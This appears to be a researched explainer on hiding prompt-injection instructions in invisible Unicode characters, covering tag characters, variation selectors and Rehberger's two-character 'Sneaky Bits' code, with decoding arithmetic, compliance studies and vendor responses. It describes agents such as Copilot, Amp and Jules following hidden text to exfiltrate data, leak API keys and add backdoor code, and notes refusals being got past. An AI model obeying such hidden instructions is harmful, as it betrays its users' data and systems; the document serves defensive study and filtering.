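# The "Sneaky Bits" disclosure of March 2025: hiding AI instructions in invisible Unicode characters

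## What the post disclosed and how to decode the hidden text

ASCII smuggling is the practice of hiding data or instructions in ordinary-looking text using Unicode characters that most programs do not display. The name comes from ASCII, a set of 128 codes that covers English letters, digits and punctuation. A person who opens an email containing these characters sees a normal message, but an AI assistant that processes it also receives the hidden text.

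*Sneaky Bits*, a March 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on his blog Embrace The Red, showed that two invisible characters are enough to hide any data, with one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Rehberger added this encoding to ASCII Smuggler, his public web tool for writing and decoding hidden text. He also added an encoding that uses variation selectors, a set of 256 invisible characters, following a scheme Paul Butler had published a few weeks earlier.

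Rehberger disclosed a technique and released a tool update with it. He reported no flaw in a named product, so defenders have no affected version to look up and no single patch to install. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, classes the use of invisible Unicode as an abuse of ordinary system features, which preventive controls cannot easily stop.

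### Why a model receives what a reader cannot see

Prompt injection is text that gets an AI model to follow an attacker's instructions. Cisco explains that it works because a language model does not separate its instructions from the data it works on. In Cisco's example, a program puts a request to translate from English to French before whatever the user types. If the user types a new instruction instead of a sentence to translate, the model may obey it. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so the victim doesn't type anything suspicious.

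Somebody may read a visible injection, and many products rely on this by asking a person to approve an action before the assistant takes it. Invisible text gets past that check. Rehberger pointed out in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* that the person checking can even help the attack, because people forward, copy and approve text without knowing what else it contains. Cisco mentions websites where people share useful prompts. Anyone who copies a prompt containing hidden text into a chat session copies the hidden text too.

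Software can read characters that a person can't see because computers store text and display it in separate steps. Unicode gives every character a number, its code point, written as U+ followed by the number in hexadecimal (base 16). The letter A is U+0041, and hexadecimal 41 is 65 in decimal. Code points run from 0 to 1,114,111, as Zanni explains in *Unicode as low-level attack primitive* (2025), and UTF-8, the usual way of storing them, uses one to four bytes for each. The letter A takes one. A font and a display program then draw the character. For some code points they correctly draw nothing, but the bytes remain in the file.

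In most browsers, the sample file from Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* shows an opening and a closing square bracket with nothing between them. A script that prints the name of every code point lists twelve more characters, beginning with TAG LATIN CAPITAL LETTER L and TAG LATIN SMALL LETTER A, which together spell "Language Log" and take up 48 bytes. Some of the blog's readers saw accented letters and odd symbols between the brackets because their browsers misdetected the encoding and displayed each byte separately. A run of garbled text in which the letter ó recurs every few characters is therefore a good reason to check the underlying code points.

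An AI assistant receives text as code points, not as the picture a reader sees, and its tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model, has to handle them. Rehberger wrote in 2024 that training data had apparently contained tag characters, so tokenizers could handle them. In *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji*, Butler (2025) found that OpenAI's tokenizer kept variation selectors as tokens.

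Hidden characters also survive many of the channels that text passes through before it reaches a model. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) use tag characters to hide an instruction in an assignment, so that a teacher can catch students who paste it into a chatbot. They sent 256 bytes of hidden text through common channels and compared the result with the original. Gmail, Outlook, Word, Google Docs, Slack and text exported from a PDF all preserved it. Posts on X and certain versions of Apple Notes on iOS lost it.

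### From tag characters to two characters

Tag characters occupy code points U+E0000 to U+E007F and include an invisible copy of printable ASCII. Unicode's designers meant them to label text by language, but abandoned that use and later reused them in a few flag emoji. On 11 January 2024, the security researcher Riley Goodside showed that tag characters could carry a prompt injection. His sample text looked harmless, but its invisible part made ChatGPT create a picture with the image generator DALL-E. According to Cisco, a Twitter user quickly pointed out that the platform's own chatbot, Grok, was vulnerable to the same attack.

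Rehberger published the first ASCII Smuggler on 14 January, three days after Goodside's post. He named the wider practice in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions*, and stressed there that models could write tag characters as well as read them. An update described in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler* let the tool decode web addresses before searching them, and highlight hidden text where it appeared among the visible words.

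Butler started from a Hacker News comment suggesting that a single emoji could in theory hold unlimited data by using the invisible joiner that combines several emoji into one. On 8 February 2025, he published a method that instead used variation selectors, which are meant to set the appearance of the character before them. Unicode has 256 of these, enough to represent every value of a byte. Software is supposed to preserve even selectors it does not recognize, so that current programs do not damage text written to a later version of the standard. The same rule helps a hidden message survive copying and pasting. Butler attached his message to a smiling face and noted that any other character would work. As far as Rehberger could tell, even this base character was unnecessary.

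Rehberger says Butler's scheme inspired him to go further. An earlier web tool, Neatnik's *Steganographr*, already converted private messages into binary and then into zero-width characters. The March 2025 post is better read as a warning to people who build and defend AI systems, with a decoder supplied, than as the invention of a new kind of code.

### Decoding the letter A

The hidden characters are invisible on screen, so decoding starts from a list of the code points in the suspect text. ASCII Smuggler looks for tag characters by default and also decodes or highlights other invisible characters. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and knowing it helps when a tool returns nothing or nonsense.

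| Form of the letter A | Code points used | Bytes for A | 100 letters, code points | 100 letters, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | U+0041 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Tag character | U+E0041 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Variation selector | U+E0131 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Sneaky Bits | eight characters, each U+2062 or U+2064 | 24 | 800 | 2,400 |

Subtracting hexadecimal E0000 from a tag character's code point gives the ASCII code, so U+E0041 becomes 41, the letter A. Each hidden letter is one code point. Cisco loosely describes it as a tag followed by the letter, and a decoder written from that description will look for pairs that do not exist. Some tools also put the markers U+E0001 before the message and U+E007F after it, which is an option in Microsoft's *ascii_smuggler_converter*. These markers carry no letter.

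Tag characters can also appear in text that hides no message. The Welsh flag emoji consists of a plain flag, U+1F3F4, then tag characters that spell "gbwls", then U+E007F. Microsoft (2026) found that its first detection rule for email, which flagged anything in the tag range, repeatedly matched the flags of Wales, England and Scotland. The improved rule unexpectedly matched roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Most came from a phishing campaign whose senders had placed a single invisible tag space inside words such as "funding" to break them up for spam filters. These messages are hostile, but a decoder returns only one or more spaces from them because they contain no instruction to an AI model.

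**Variation selectors.** Butler's scheme encodes bytes 0–15 as U+FE00–U+FE0F and bytes 16–255 as U+E0100–U+E01EF. A selector in the higher range is decoded by subtracting hexadecimal E0100 and adding 16. For U+E0131, the subtraction gives hexadecimal 31, or 49, and adding 16 gives 65, the letter A. Rehberger, who calls the characters "Variant Selectors", describes mapping VS1 to VS256 onto raw bytes and credits Butler. If the selectors are taken in order, the result is the same, because byte 65 maps to VS66, which is U+E0131. Microsoft's *variation_selector_smuggler_converter*, part of its PyRIT toolkit for testing AI systems, also uses this mapping.

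Butler's sample decoder reads only the first unbroken run of selectors in a text. Ordinary emoji often carry U+FE0F, the selector for the colourful version of a symbol. If one of these emoji comes before the hidden message, the decoder returns a single meaningless byte, 15, and never reaches the rest. It also fails when the message is spread out with one selector after each visible letter. A careful search decodes every run of selectors separately, then tries them joined together.

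By default, Rehberger's Sneaky Bits encoding uses U+2062 ("invisible times") for 0 and U+2064 ("invisible plus") for 1. The letter A is number 65, or 01000001 in binary, so it becomes one U+2062, one U+2064, five U+2062s and a final U+2064.

To reverse this, a decoder discards everything except the two characters, writes them as zeros and ones, splits the result into groups of eight, and reads the groups as UTF-8 bytes. Microsoft's *SneakyBitsSmugglerConverter* decodes this way. The two characters appear repeatedly as E2 81 A2 and E2 81 A4 in a raw byte listing, and as %E2%81%A2 and %E2%81%A4 in a web address.

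Someone decoding an unfamiliar pair of invisible characters has to work out which one represents 0. In English text, it is the first character in each group of eight, because every ASCII code is below 128 and its eight-bit form therefore starts with 0. Swapping the two turns the letter A into 10111110, a byte that cannot begin a UTF-8 character, so the mistake is immediately obvious.

The post leaves one point unsettled for text in other scripts. Rehberger explains the encoding as a way of writing the bits of a code point, but the sample prompt at the end of Embrace The Red's post asks for the bits of the text in UTF-8. For the letter A these are identical. They differ for the Chinese character 中, whose code point is U+4E2D. Written out as a code point it needs 16 bits:

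0100111000101101

UTF-8 stores the same character as three bytes, E4 B8 AD, or 24 bits. A decoder that reads the 16-bit form as UTF-8 prints "N-", because 4E and 2D are the codes for a capital N and a hyphen. UTF-8 is the sensible first guess because Microsoft's version works on bytes. If the output is a short string of unrelated letters and symbols, it may be 16-bit text rather than noise, so the bits are worth rereading in groups of 16.

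### Why accept six times the size

Rehberger calls his encoding "quite wasteful". Hiding a 100-letter sentence takes 2,400 bytes, compared with 400 for tag characters or variation selectors. His encoding can also hide Chinese text or a computer file, while tag characters can spell only ASCII. Butler's variation selectors can already carry any sequence of bytes, and they take up a sixth of the space for English text.

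Sneaky Bits produces longer hidden text than the first two encodings, but it needs only two distinct characters. The tag range contains 128 code points and there are 256 variation selectors, so a filter that removes those 384 code points blocks the first two encodings completely, though it also breaks some emoji. Sneaky Bits is harder to filter because both Rehberger's tool and Microsoft's version let the user replace the default pair, U+2062 and U+2064. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, built the same kind of code from the zero-width space, U+200B, and the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, which a filter that looks only for the default pair would miss. The practical question is therefore which invisible characters an application needs to accept, rather than which known ranges to block.

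The length also makes the attack easier to detect or block. A program can easily count eight hundred invisible characters in a two-line email, and a long payload is more likely to exceed a limit on input size. Rehberger lists both checks among his countermeasures.

### The risks Rehberger names, and his caveats

Some of the risks come from text entering an application. Attackers can hide instructions for a language model, or use invisible characters in phishing and in "text salting", the padding of a message with characters that confuse automated filters. Other risks involve data leaving the application. A prompt injection can make a model append private data to a link as invisible characters, which sends the data to the attacker's server when the user opens the link. Data can also leak when a user copies an assistant's answer and pastes it elsewhere without knowing that it contains hidden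 data. ASCII Smuggler has an option to decode hidden text from a URL, which helps with checking suspicious links.

Rehberger writes that many models interpret tag characters directly as instructions, but that for the other two encodings an attacker would have to explain the encoding to the model or rely on its ability to run code. He got mixed results when he asked chatbots to write Sneaky Bits without being able to run code, though he expected models to improve.

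He also warns against reading too much into a single find. A few hidden characters are normal, because some emoji contain variation selectors and right-to-left languages use invisible marks to control text direction. He also thinks his tool probably does not cover every invisible character. MITRE ATT&CK describes one such group, the private-use characters, which Unicode reserves for custom purposes and which usually appear blank when no font defines them. The GlassWorm malware has used them to hide its code from people reading it in an editor. A text may therefore contain hidden characters even if ASCII Smuggler finds none, so the full list of code points is better evidence.

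## Whether an AI assistant will act on hidden text

An assistant acts on hidden text only when three conditions are met. The characters must reach the model without being stripped out along the way. The model must be able to decode them, either unaided or with a tool. It must then treat the decoded text as an instruction and follow it, rather than ignore it, report it to the user or refuse.

A failed attack does not show which condition was missing. If an assistant responds normally to a question containing a hidden order, the model may never have received the characters, may have been unable to decode them, or may have decoded the order but not followed it. A filter that removes the characters works only until somebody changes it or text arrives by a route it does not cover. A model that cannot decode them may be replaced by one that can, or a developer may give the assistant a tool for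 running code that makes decoding possible. A model that refuses the order once may follow it on another attempt.

Someone testing a product can hide a harmless word in a prompt and openly ask the assistant to decode it. If the answer is correct, the characters reached the model and the model can read them when asked to. The only remaining question is whether it will follow hidden instructions. A wrong answer is less conclusive, so the test is worth repeating with another encoding.

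### What models can read with and without tools

According to Rehberger, many models read tag characters directly but need help with variation selectors. A plausible reason, though only a guess, is that tag characters appeared more often in training data. Length does not explain the difference, because both encodings use one invisible character per English letter, and a model could in principle learn either as a second alphabet.

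Butler reported that models did not "even seem willing to try" decoding variation selectors internally, but some succeeded when they could run code. Google's Gemini 2 Flash decoded one of his hidden messages in seven seconds, using an agent called Codename Goose and a service for running code from Butler's employer.

Sneaky Bits is harder for a model to decode without tools, because the model has to read eight characters in the right order for every letter, and one dropped character shifts all the bits after it. A short script avoids these errors. In Embrace The Red's March 2025 post, the prompt that gave Rehberger mixed results without tools worked on ChatGPT 4.5 with Code Interpreter, a feature that runs programs. But that prompt asked the chatbots to write Sneaky Bits and included a worked example, so the trials are better evidence of whether a model can smuggle data out than of whether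 it will obey a hidden message it receives.

### The Reverse CAPTCHA study

Graves's Reverse CAPTCHA study directly measured whether models obey hidden text. Graves attached invisible instructions to 30 trivia questions, so that a person would see only the question but a model might follow the instructions. The name reverses the idea of an ordinary CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve but programs cannot.

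The study covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Graves wrote the instructions in tag characters or in a binary code, framed them in two ways, and ran the models with and without tools. He also used four levels of hint, from none to explicit decoding instructions. The binary code used two zero-width characters, so the experiment tests the principle behind Sneaky Bits but not Rehberger's default pair, invisible times and invisible plus. Zero-width characters are common in ordinary web text, and a model may handle the rarer default pair differently.

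Across 8,308 outputs, models followed hidden instructions much more often when they had tools. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in 0.8% of outputs without tools and 49.2% with tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 0.1% to 20.6%. Graves measured such gaps with Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions on which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The largest gap in the study was 1.37, which matches the Haiku figures. If the outputs were spread evenly over the models and tool settings, each percentage would be based on about 830 outputs, and GPT-5.2's 0.1% would represent a single output.

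These percentages combine all the hint levels, so they don't measure how likely a real attack is to succeed. With no hint, compliance was at most 1.1% when models had no tools and ranged from 0 to 11% when they did. Explicit decoding instructions raised compliance by as much as 95 percentage points for one model and encoding. A code tool lets a model decode invisible characters, but without a hint, usually nothing prompts it to do so.

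Even an 11% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can send the same document to many people. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 90%. At a rate of 1.1%, it would be about 20%.

Older models sometimes failed far more often, even without an obvious hint. The security company Trend Micro, which sells a filter against this attack, ran a tag-character test from NVIDIA's Garak scanner on seven models. In Trend Micro's example, a question about the capital of France precedes a hidden instruction to print a silly sentence instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 87.5% of the tests, its second version 56.25%, Claude 3 Opus 12.5%, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct about 3%. All the results are multiples of 1/32, which suggests only 32 attempts per model.

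Anthropic may have trained its later models to resist the attack, or Graves's questions may have made it harder. The two tests differ in too many ways to tell. But they are evidence against the idea that a more capable model is always more exposed, since Claude 3 Opus, the largest of its generation, did slightly better than the small Claude 3 Haiku, at 15.62%.

### Why GPT-5.2 followed the harder code

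In the Reverse CAPTCHA study, GPT-5.2 with tools and hints followed instructions hidden in the binary encoding about 70% of the time, but almost never followed those hidden in tag characters. If decoding skill were what mattered, the rate for tag characters should be higher, because a program that subtracts a fixed number from each character is easier to write than one that turns groups of eight invisible characters into letters.

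Reluctance to obey is not a good explanation either, because the same model followed the binary version. That leaves the first condition, since the tag characters may not have reached the model in a usable form. Graves suspects that differences between tokenizers are the cause. Across the study, OpenAI's models were better at decoding the zero-width code, and Anthropic's were better at decoding tag characters.

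Filtering would produce the same pattern. Rehberger believes that OpenAI removes tag characters before they reach its models, and a filter limited to tag characters would let zero-width ones through. Graves's experiment could not separate the two explanations, so it is an inference that filtering caused the result. Goodside's 2024 demonstration makes filtering more plausible. It worked on ChatGPT, so at least one earlier OpenAI model could read tag characters.

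A product built on GPT-5.2 could score almost perfectly on a tag-character test and still follow a binary message when it has a code tool and a decoding hint. To find out whether their products are exposed, developers need to test each encoding separately, with the tools their users will have.

### Small visible cues

Several of Rehberger's successful demonstrations included visible hints, so they conflict less with Graves's low unhinted rates than they seem to. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, he attacked a coding assistant built on Claude models. He wrote that adding a short visible phrase telling the assistant to decode and run what followed improved reliability. In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, an even shorter visible lead-in to the hidden text "helped quite a bit" against another coding agent.

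A cue like this gives a model a reason to look for hidden text. A human reviewer can also see the cue, though a few bland words in a long source file are easy to miss. An unexplained request to decode or carry out something, with nothing visible after it, is therefore a good reason to list the text's code points.

Rehberger found that models followed hidden text less reliably than ordinary text, even with the cue, and the latest Claude models at the time sometimes refused to act on it. His posts show that an attack can work, but he usually does not report how many attempts failed, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Graves's rates come from trivia questions, so they cannot show how a coding agent behaves halfway through a task.

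Graves also left out Google's Gemini models, for which Rehberger's evidence is strongest. Rehberger first reported the problem to Google in February 2024, when he considered the models less capable. In Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, he wrote that Gemini had often, but not always, followed instructions in tag characters since version 2.5. The visible text in that demonstration was an ordinary request to add a comment to some code and did not mention decoding. By November 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he was calling Gemini 3 "exceptional" at interpreting invisible instructions. Graves's unhinted figures should not be applied to products that run on Gemini.

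### FireTail's tests of chat assistants

FireTail, which sells monitoring for AI systems, tested both single-character encodings on popular assistants. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reported FireTail's September 2025 results for tag characters, and FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* reported the January 2026 results for variation selectors. A tick in FireTail's own results table means the attack worked, although a reader could easily mistake it for a pass.

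| Assistant | Tag characters, September 2025 | Variation selectors, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Attack worked | Attack worked |
| Grok | Attack worked | Worked on a second attempt |
| DeepSeek | Attack worked | Failed |
| ChatGPT | Failed; characters apparently removed | Failed |
| Claude | Failed; characters apparently removed | Failed |
| Copilot | Failed; characters apparently removed | Not listed |
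| Meta | Not listed | Failed |

The January attack on Gemini succeeded only with a lot of help from the testers. When FireTail hid the word "hello" in a smiling face, Gemini noticed unusual characters but could not decipher them. It recognised the word after the testers asked whether a particular sequence of bytes matched an ASCII string. It carried out hidden commands only after they explained how to calculate the letter from each selector.

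In the final demonstration, the visible text also claimed that the user was hurrying to a meeting and wanted no explanation. Gemini printed the phrase specified in the hidden command. The decoding instructions were visible, so anyone reading the prompt could have told that it contained hidden text. The testers were also the users and had asked for the decoding themselves. To carry out the attack by email, a stranger would have to include the same instructions without alerting the recipient and persuade the assistant to follow the sender's commands.

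FireTail gives no model versions or counts of attempts, so the table is only a rough guide to what was possible at the time. DeepSeek's two results still show that a model can be vulnerable to one encoding but not another. The finding that Claude apparently removed tag characters seems to conflict with Rehberger's demonstrations on products that use Claude models. However, a chat website and a coding tool can process text differently before it reaches the same model, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

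### Obeying text once it is decoded

Whether a model follows hidden text depends partly on where the text appears. In February 2026, Rehberger used tag characters to hide a sentence in a Skill, a file of written instructions that extends what an agent can do. Agents are supposed to follow Skills, so the sentence was in a place where instructions normally appear. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes Claude following it and running a command. Rehberger had turned on automatic approval of commands for the recording.

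When he tried again on 10 February, the coding agent Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. He could not tell whether this was a deliberate fix. Anthropic's chat site, claude.ai, had no such protection for Skills when he checked at about the same time.

Refusals also depend on what the hidden text asks for. When Rehberger tested Antigravity, Google's coding program, Gemini 3 and Claude often refused to download and run a remote program, but he got past the refusals with both models. He describes such refusals as suggestions rather than a security boundary. In his experience, Antigravity's planning mode and higher reasoning setting resisted prompt injection better but did not stop it entirely. Graves's trivia questions do not measure this kind of resistance, because obeying their hidden text does no damage.

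Tests of these encodings on models released later in 2026 are hard to find. Aiersilan and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that several leading models follow instructions in tag characters, citing findings that security researchers had been reporting since 2024. Rehberger expects models to get better at decoding, so any test is worth repeating after a model upgrade.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, offers more recent evidence on whether assistants obey hidden text, separate from whether they can decode it. In a test published in November, he gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for complete worked answers. The printed page showed five questions, and a sixth appeared only in the text that software extracts from the file. Howard does not describe the sixth question as Unicode-encoded, so the assistants apparently had nothing to decode. Both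 noticed something odd about the document but still solved the extra problem.

The hidden request was easy to accept because it was harmless and closely resembled the work Howard had asked for. Rehberger's hidden text for Jules similarly looked like the next step of a coding task the user had already assigned. An assistant that would refuse an outlandish hidden order may still accept one that looks like part of the job, so testing it only with outlandish orders will make it look safer than it is.

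## How vendors responded and who they think should fix it

The public vendor responses concern tag characters. Rehberger's March 2025 post mentions no response to Sneaky Bits, but it also names no flawed product, so no company had a report to answer. His later reports on coding agents all used tag characters. A vendor's assurance about "ASCII smuggling" may therefore cover only tag characters.

FireTail made the last report in this table, and Rehberger made the others.

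| Product | Date of report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 17 January 2024 | Exploit no longer worked by 2 July 2024 |
| Google's Gemini models | 22 February 2024 | Google accepted a valid bug; no fix by August 2025 |
| Google Jules | 26 May 2025 | Still vulnerable on 15 August 2025 |
| Sourcegraph's Amp | 14 June 2025 | Fixed quickly |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July 2025 | Resolved by 8 August 2025 |
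| Gemini in Google Workspace | 18 September 2025 | Google took no action |

### Microsoft and the data hidden in a link

Three days after he published ASCII Smuggler, Rehberger reported to Microsoft that Copilot, its assistant for email and office documents, was vulnerable to the technique. Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. He objected that the rating would be wrong if the technique formed part of a longer attack. Microsoft didn't reply, so he built the longer attack and submitted it on 10 February 2024. Microsoft opened an internal case three days later.

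Rehberger described the attack in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. It began with instructions in an email or a shared document. When the user asked Copilot about the email or document, Copilot followed the instructions and searched for other messages without asking permission. It then wrote what it found in tag characters at the end of a link. In an example from Candid.Technology's *AI chatbots are vulnerable to data theft via hidden Unicode characters*, the invisible part of the link contained the sales figure for Seattle. Clicking the link sent the hidden data to Rehberger's server. In March he showed Microsoft that the same method could steal one-time login codes for Slack.

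In this attack, tag characters mainly served to hide the stolen data in Copilot's answers. The attacker's instructions could be in ordinary text, although Rehberger included one encoded example to teach Copilot how to write the hidden characters. A filter on incoming text would have removed that example and perhaps made the attack less reliable, but catching the stolen data would have required checking Copilot's answers as well.

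Microsoft asked for time to prepare a fix, and Rehberger went public on 24 August 2024, seven months after his first report. His exploits had stopped working by then, and Copilot no longer seemed to display links. He asked Microsoft to explain the fix so that other companies could learn from it, but got no answer.

Candid.Technology, citing Ars Technica, gave a later date, saying Copilot remained vulnerable until late September 2024, when Microsoft began stripping hidden characters from users' input. Both accounts can be right if Microsoft blocked the links first and the characters afterwards. In that case, anyone who reran the old exploit in July and saw it fail could have wrongly concluded that Copilot no longer accepted hidden text.

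### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI protected its own website before it protected its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. By autumn 2024, according to Candid.Technology, the ChatGPT site no longer processed tag characters, but the API had done so until recently. Between the two changes, every application built on OpenAI's models needed its own filter.

In his 2025 post on Amp, Rehberger wrote that OpenAI seemed to be the only vendor to have dealt with the problem in the model or the API. His Embrace The Red post that March had credited "a few vendors" with API fixes, without naming them. The later statement is more specific but still an outsider's observation, and he cites no description by OpenAI of what it removes. In Graves's study, GPT-5.2 followed instructions hidden in zero-width characters, which suggests that any filter is narrow.

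Anthropic left the problem to developers. In a post about Amazon Q on Embrace The Red, Rehberger wrote that, to his knowledge, Anthropic did not intend to stop its models from interpreting tag characters as instructions. However, Cyber Security News reported that Claude appeared to remove these characters in FireTail's September 2025 comparison.

A filter in Anthropic's own chat assistant would explain both findings. A coding agent from another company sends its text to the model through the API, so the text never passes through that filter. A developer who sees Claude pass a public comparison therefore learns little about another company's product that uses a Claude model.

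Protection can also differ between two products from one company, or between two ways of giving text to the same product. For his February 2026 work on agent Skills, Rehberger took a Skill on security practices from OpenAI's curated collection and added an instruction, invisible to human reviewers, to download and run a program. Claude Code soon began to refuse such files, but claude.ai did not, although FireTail had found Claude resistant five months earlier. One possible explanation is that claude.ai removed invisible characters from typed messages but not from Skill files.

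Embrace The Red's post on Skills also reports that the attack worked in GitHub Copilot when it ran a Claude 4.5 model. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, whose own Copilot had passed FireTail's test.

A better-documented Anthropic fix from March 2026 is easy to confuse with the change in Claude Code. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes links that opened claude.ai with a prompt already filled in. Certain HTML tags in the prompt were invisible in the text box but still reached Claude. HTML tags are web page markup, unrelated to Unicode tag characters, so this fix is not evidence that Anthropic filters invisible Unicode.

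### Two coding agents that filtered for themselves

With Amp and Amazon Q, the job of fixing the problem fell to the application builders. In a demonstration against Amp, hidden instructions made the agent find an API key stored on the developer's machine, add it to a web address and open that address, which leaked the key. Sourcegraph, which makes Amp, fixed the problem quickly after Rehberger reported it. As far as he could tell, the company cleaned the input, which Embrace The Red called "a simple and effective fix".

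Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than a million downloads, followed hidden instructions in a file it was asked to explain. Rehberger combined this with a separate flaw to run any command on the user's computer. He had trouble finding where to report the problem, and first used an email address from the project's GitHub page. Amazon then sent him to HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, where Amazon's AI products were not yet in scope. Amazon still resolved the report within five weeks.

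Amazon told Rehberger it would not publish an advisory or a CVE, the numbered public record that security teams use to track a vulnerability. A scanner that compares installed software with the CVE list would therefore miss an old, vulnerable copy of Amazon Q. Rehberger could only advise people to run the latest version.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, now tells its customers to filter tag characters themselves. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* calls such measures "fundamental components for critical generative AI applications rather than optional additions". AWS supplies sample code and settings for Bedrock, its service for building on AI models, but customers have to implement them.

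### Google's accepted bug and its later refusal

Google accepted Rehberger's February 2024 report as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. The bug became more serious while it remained open, because newer Gemini models followed hidden text more often.

Jules, Google's coding agent, inherited the problem. A developer can assign Jules a GitHub issue, a written request or bug report for a software project. In Rehberger's demonstration, Jules copied the issue's text, including the invisible characters, and drew up a plan. The plan was approved automatically, and Jules then added a backdoor function to the code, compiled it and ran it. The backdoor function appeared in the plan, so a developer who opened each step could have noticed it.

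Google asked to see Rehberger's write-up before publication, and he sent it a week ahead. By the time he published, Jules had moved from beta to general release, and he had heard nothing about a fix. On his blog, Embrace The Red, he advised users to keep Jules away from private code and secrets, and not to assign it issues from people they did not trust.

FireTail's report the following month concerned Gemini's access to email and calendars. Its researcher Viktor Markopoulos, writing as vict0ni, describes sending a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting", which Gemini read to the recipient as "Meeting. It is optional." He could also replace the description, meeting link and organiser's details that Gemini reported, and one test invitation presented Barack Obama as the organiser. The recipient did not have to accept the invitation, because Gemini read the event as soon as it was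 in the calendar.

Google declined to act. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes the company as saying the attack "can only result in social engineering", that is, deceiving a person. Google added that a change "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) interpreted this as Google placing responsibility on the user.

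The refusal seems inconsistent with Google's decision nineteen months earlier. One possible explanation is that Rehberger reported how the models behaved, whereas FireTail reported a consequence, and the reviewers judged only whether that consequence was serious enough. Microsoft used similar reasoning when it first assessed Copilot, but changed its mind when Rehberger demonstrated theft.

Google has shown little sign of change since then. Gemini still followed hidden instructions when Rehberger tested it that November and, with help, when FireTail tested it the following January. In February 2026 Rehberger listed Gemini, Claude and Grok as models known to interpret tag characters as instructions. He says he told every major model vendor about the behaviour, but he records no fix by xAI, which makes Grok.

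### Does the calendar attack depend on social engineering?

Google has a reasonable case, because the calendar demonstration harms the recipient only if that person believes a false organiser or opens a false link. Attackers can tell the same lies in visible text, and have done so in email for decades. Removing invisible characters would also not stop attacks on the assistant that use instructions written in plain words. Willing (2026), in *A Google Calendar Invite, a Hidden Prompt*, reported that researchers at the security company Miggo had used an ordinary calendar invitation to attack Gemini by exploiting the assistant's use of natural language.

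Google's claim that filtering would not make users less prone to social engineering is too strong, at least for this attack. People usually defend against social engineering by looking carefully at what a stranger has sent, but that does not help here because the invitation looks harmless in the calendar and the false details come from the user's own assistant. The attack works even if the user does not accept the invitation. Filtering out the invisible characters would force the attacker to put the false details where the recipient could see them, and some recipients would notice.

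The word "only" is even harder to defend when an assistant can act. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reported FireTail's warning that a hidden command in an email could make a connected assistant search the inbox and send out contact details. This was a potential risk, and the calendar demonstration went no further than false information. Jules, however, had already run an attacker's code without anyone being deceived, except arguably the developer who assigned it the issue. The Copilot attack required the user to click, but Microsoft still fixed it.

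### One filter for everyone, or one for each application

Rehberger's emphasis has shifted. In January 2024 he wrote in Embrace The Red that applications needed to filter tag characters in both prompts and responses. By August 2025 he was stressing that Google's failure to act on the model or API affected every application built on Gemini. He still tells application builders to filter, but he wants model providers to do it too, since Sourcegraph's fix protected Amp and Amazon's protected Amazon Q, but neither changed similar products that he had not tested.

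Application builders also can't control when a new model makes their product vulnerable. A company could have tested its product on an early Gemini model, found that hidden text rarely worked, and then become vulnerable just by switching to Gemini 2.5. Google was better placed to notice the change because it trained the new model and had the bug report.

The argument for leaving the decision to application builders is that they know what their users need. A model provider that silently deletes characters changes its customers' data. A security team that uses a model to examine suspicious emails, for example, would lose the evidence it was looking for. Application builders also know where each piece of text came from, so they can treat their own instructions differently from a stranger's email, whereas the provider may receive both in a single block.

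For tag characters, I would expect few customers to miss them, and the known cost is small.

AWS notes that removing tag characters may turn the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags. A provider could remove these characters by default and let the few customers who need them turn the filter off. That would answer most of the objection that filtering alters data, and it would protect applications whose developers don't know about the problem.

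Sneaky Bits strengthens the case for filtering by application developers rather than providers, because its configurable pair of invisible characters can include ones that ordinary writing requires. Persian spelling, for instance, uses the zero-width non-joiner. A provider that removed every candidate character for every customer would damage legitimate text. Developers know what text their users need to enter, so an application that accepts only English product codes could remove all of these characters without loss.

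The argument over who should act hardly matters in the calendar case, because Google makes both the model and the application. As the model provider, it could strip tag characters before Gemini reads any event. It could also build the application so that Gemini doesn't read invitations from strangers until the user accepts them. The second measure would also help against Miggo's kind of attack, and no filter in the model's API could replace it, because a filter there couldn't detect whether the user had accepted an invitation.

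## How to filter hidden text and test the filter

Developers who can't rely on a model provider to remove hidden characters must build their own filter. They need to list every route by which text enters or leaves the assistant, decide whether to remove, replace or flag invisible characters, make exceptions for legitimate uses, and test the filter on every route.

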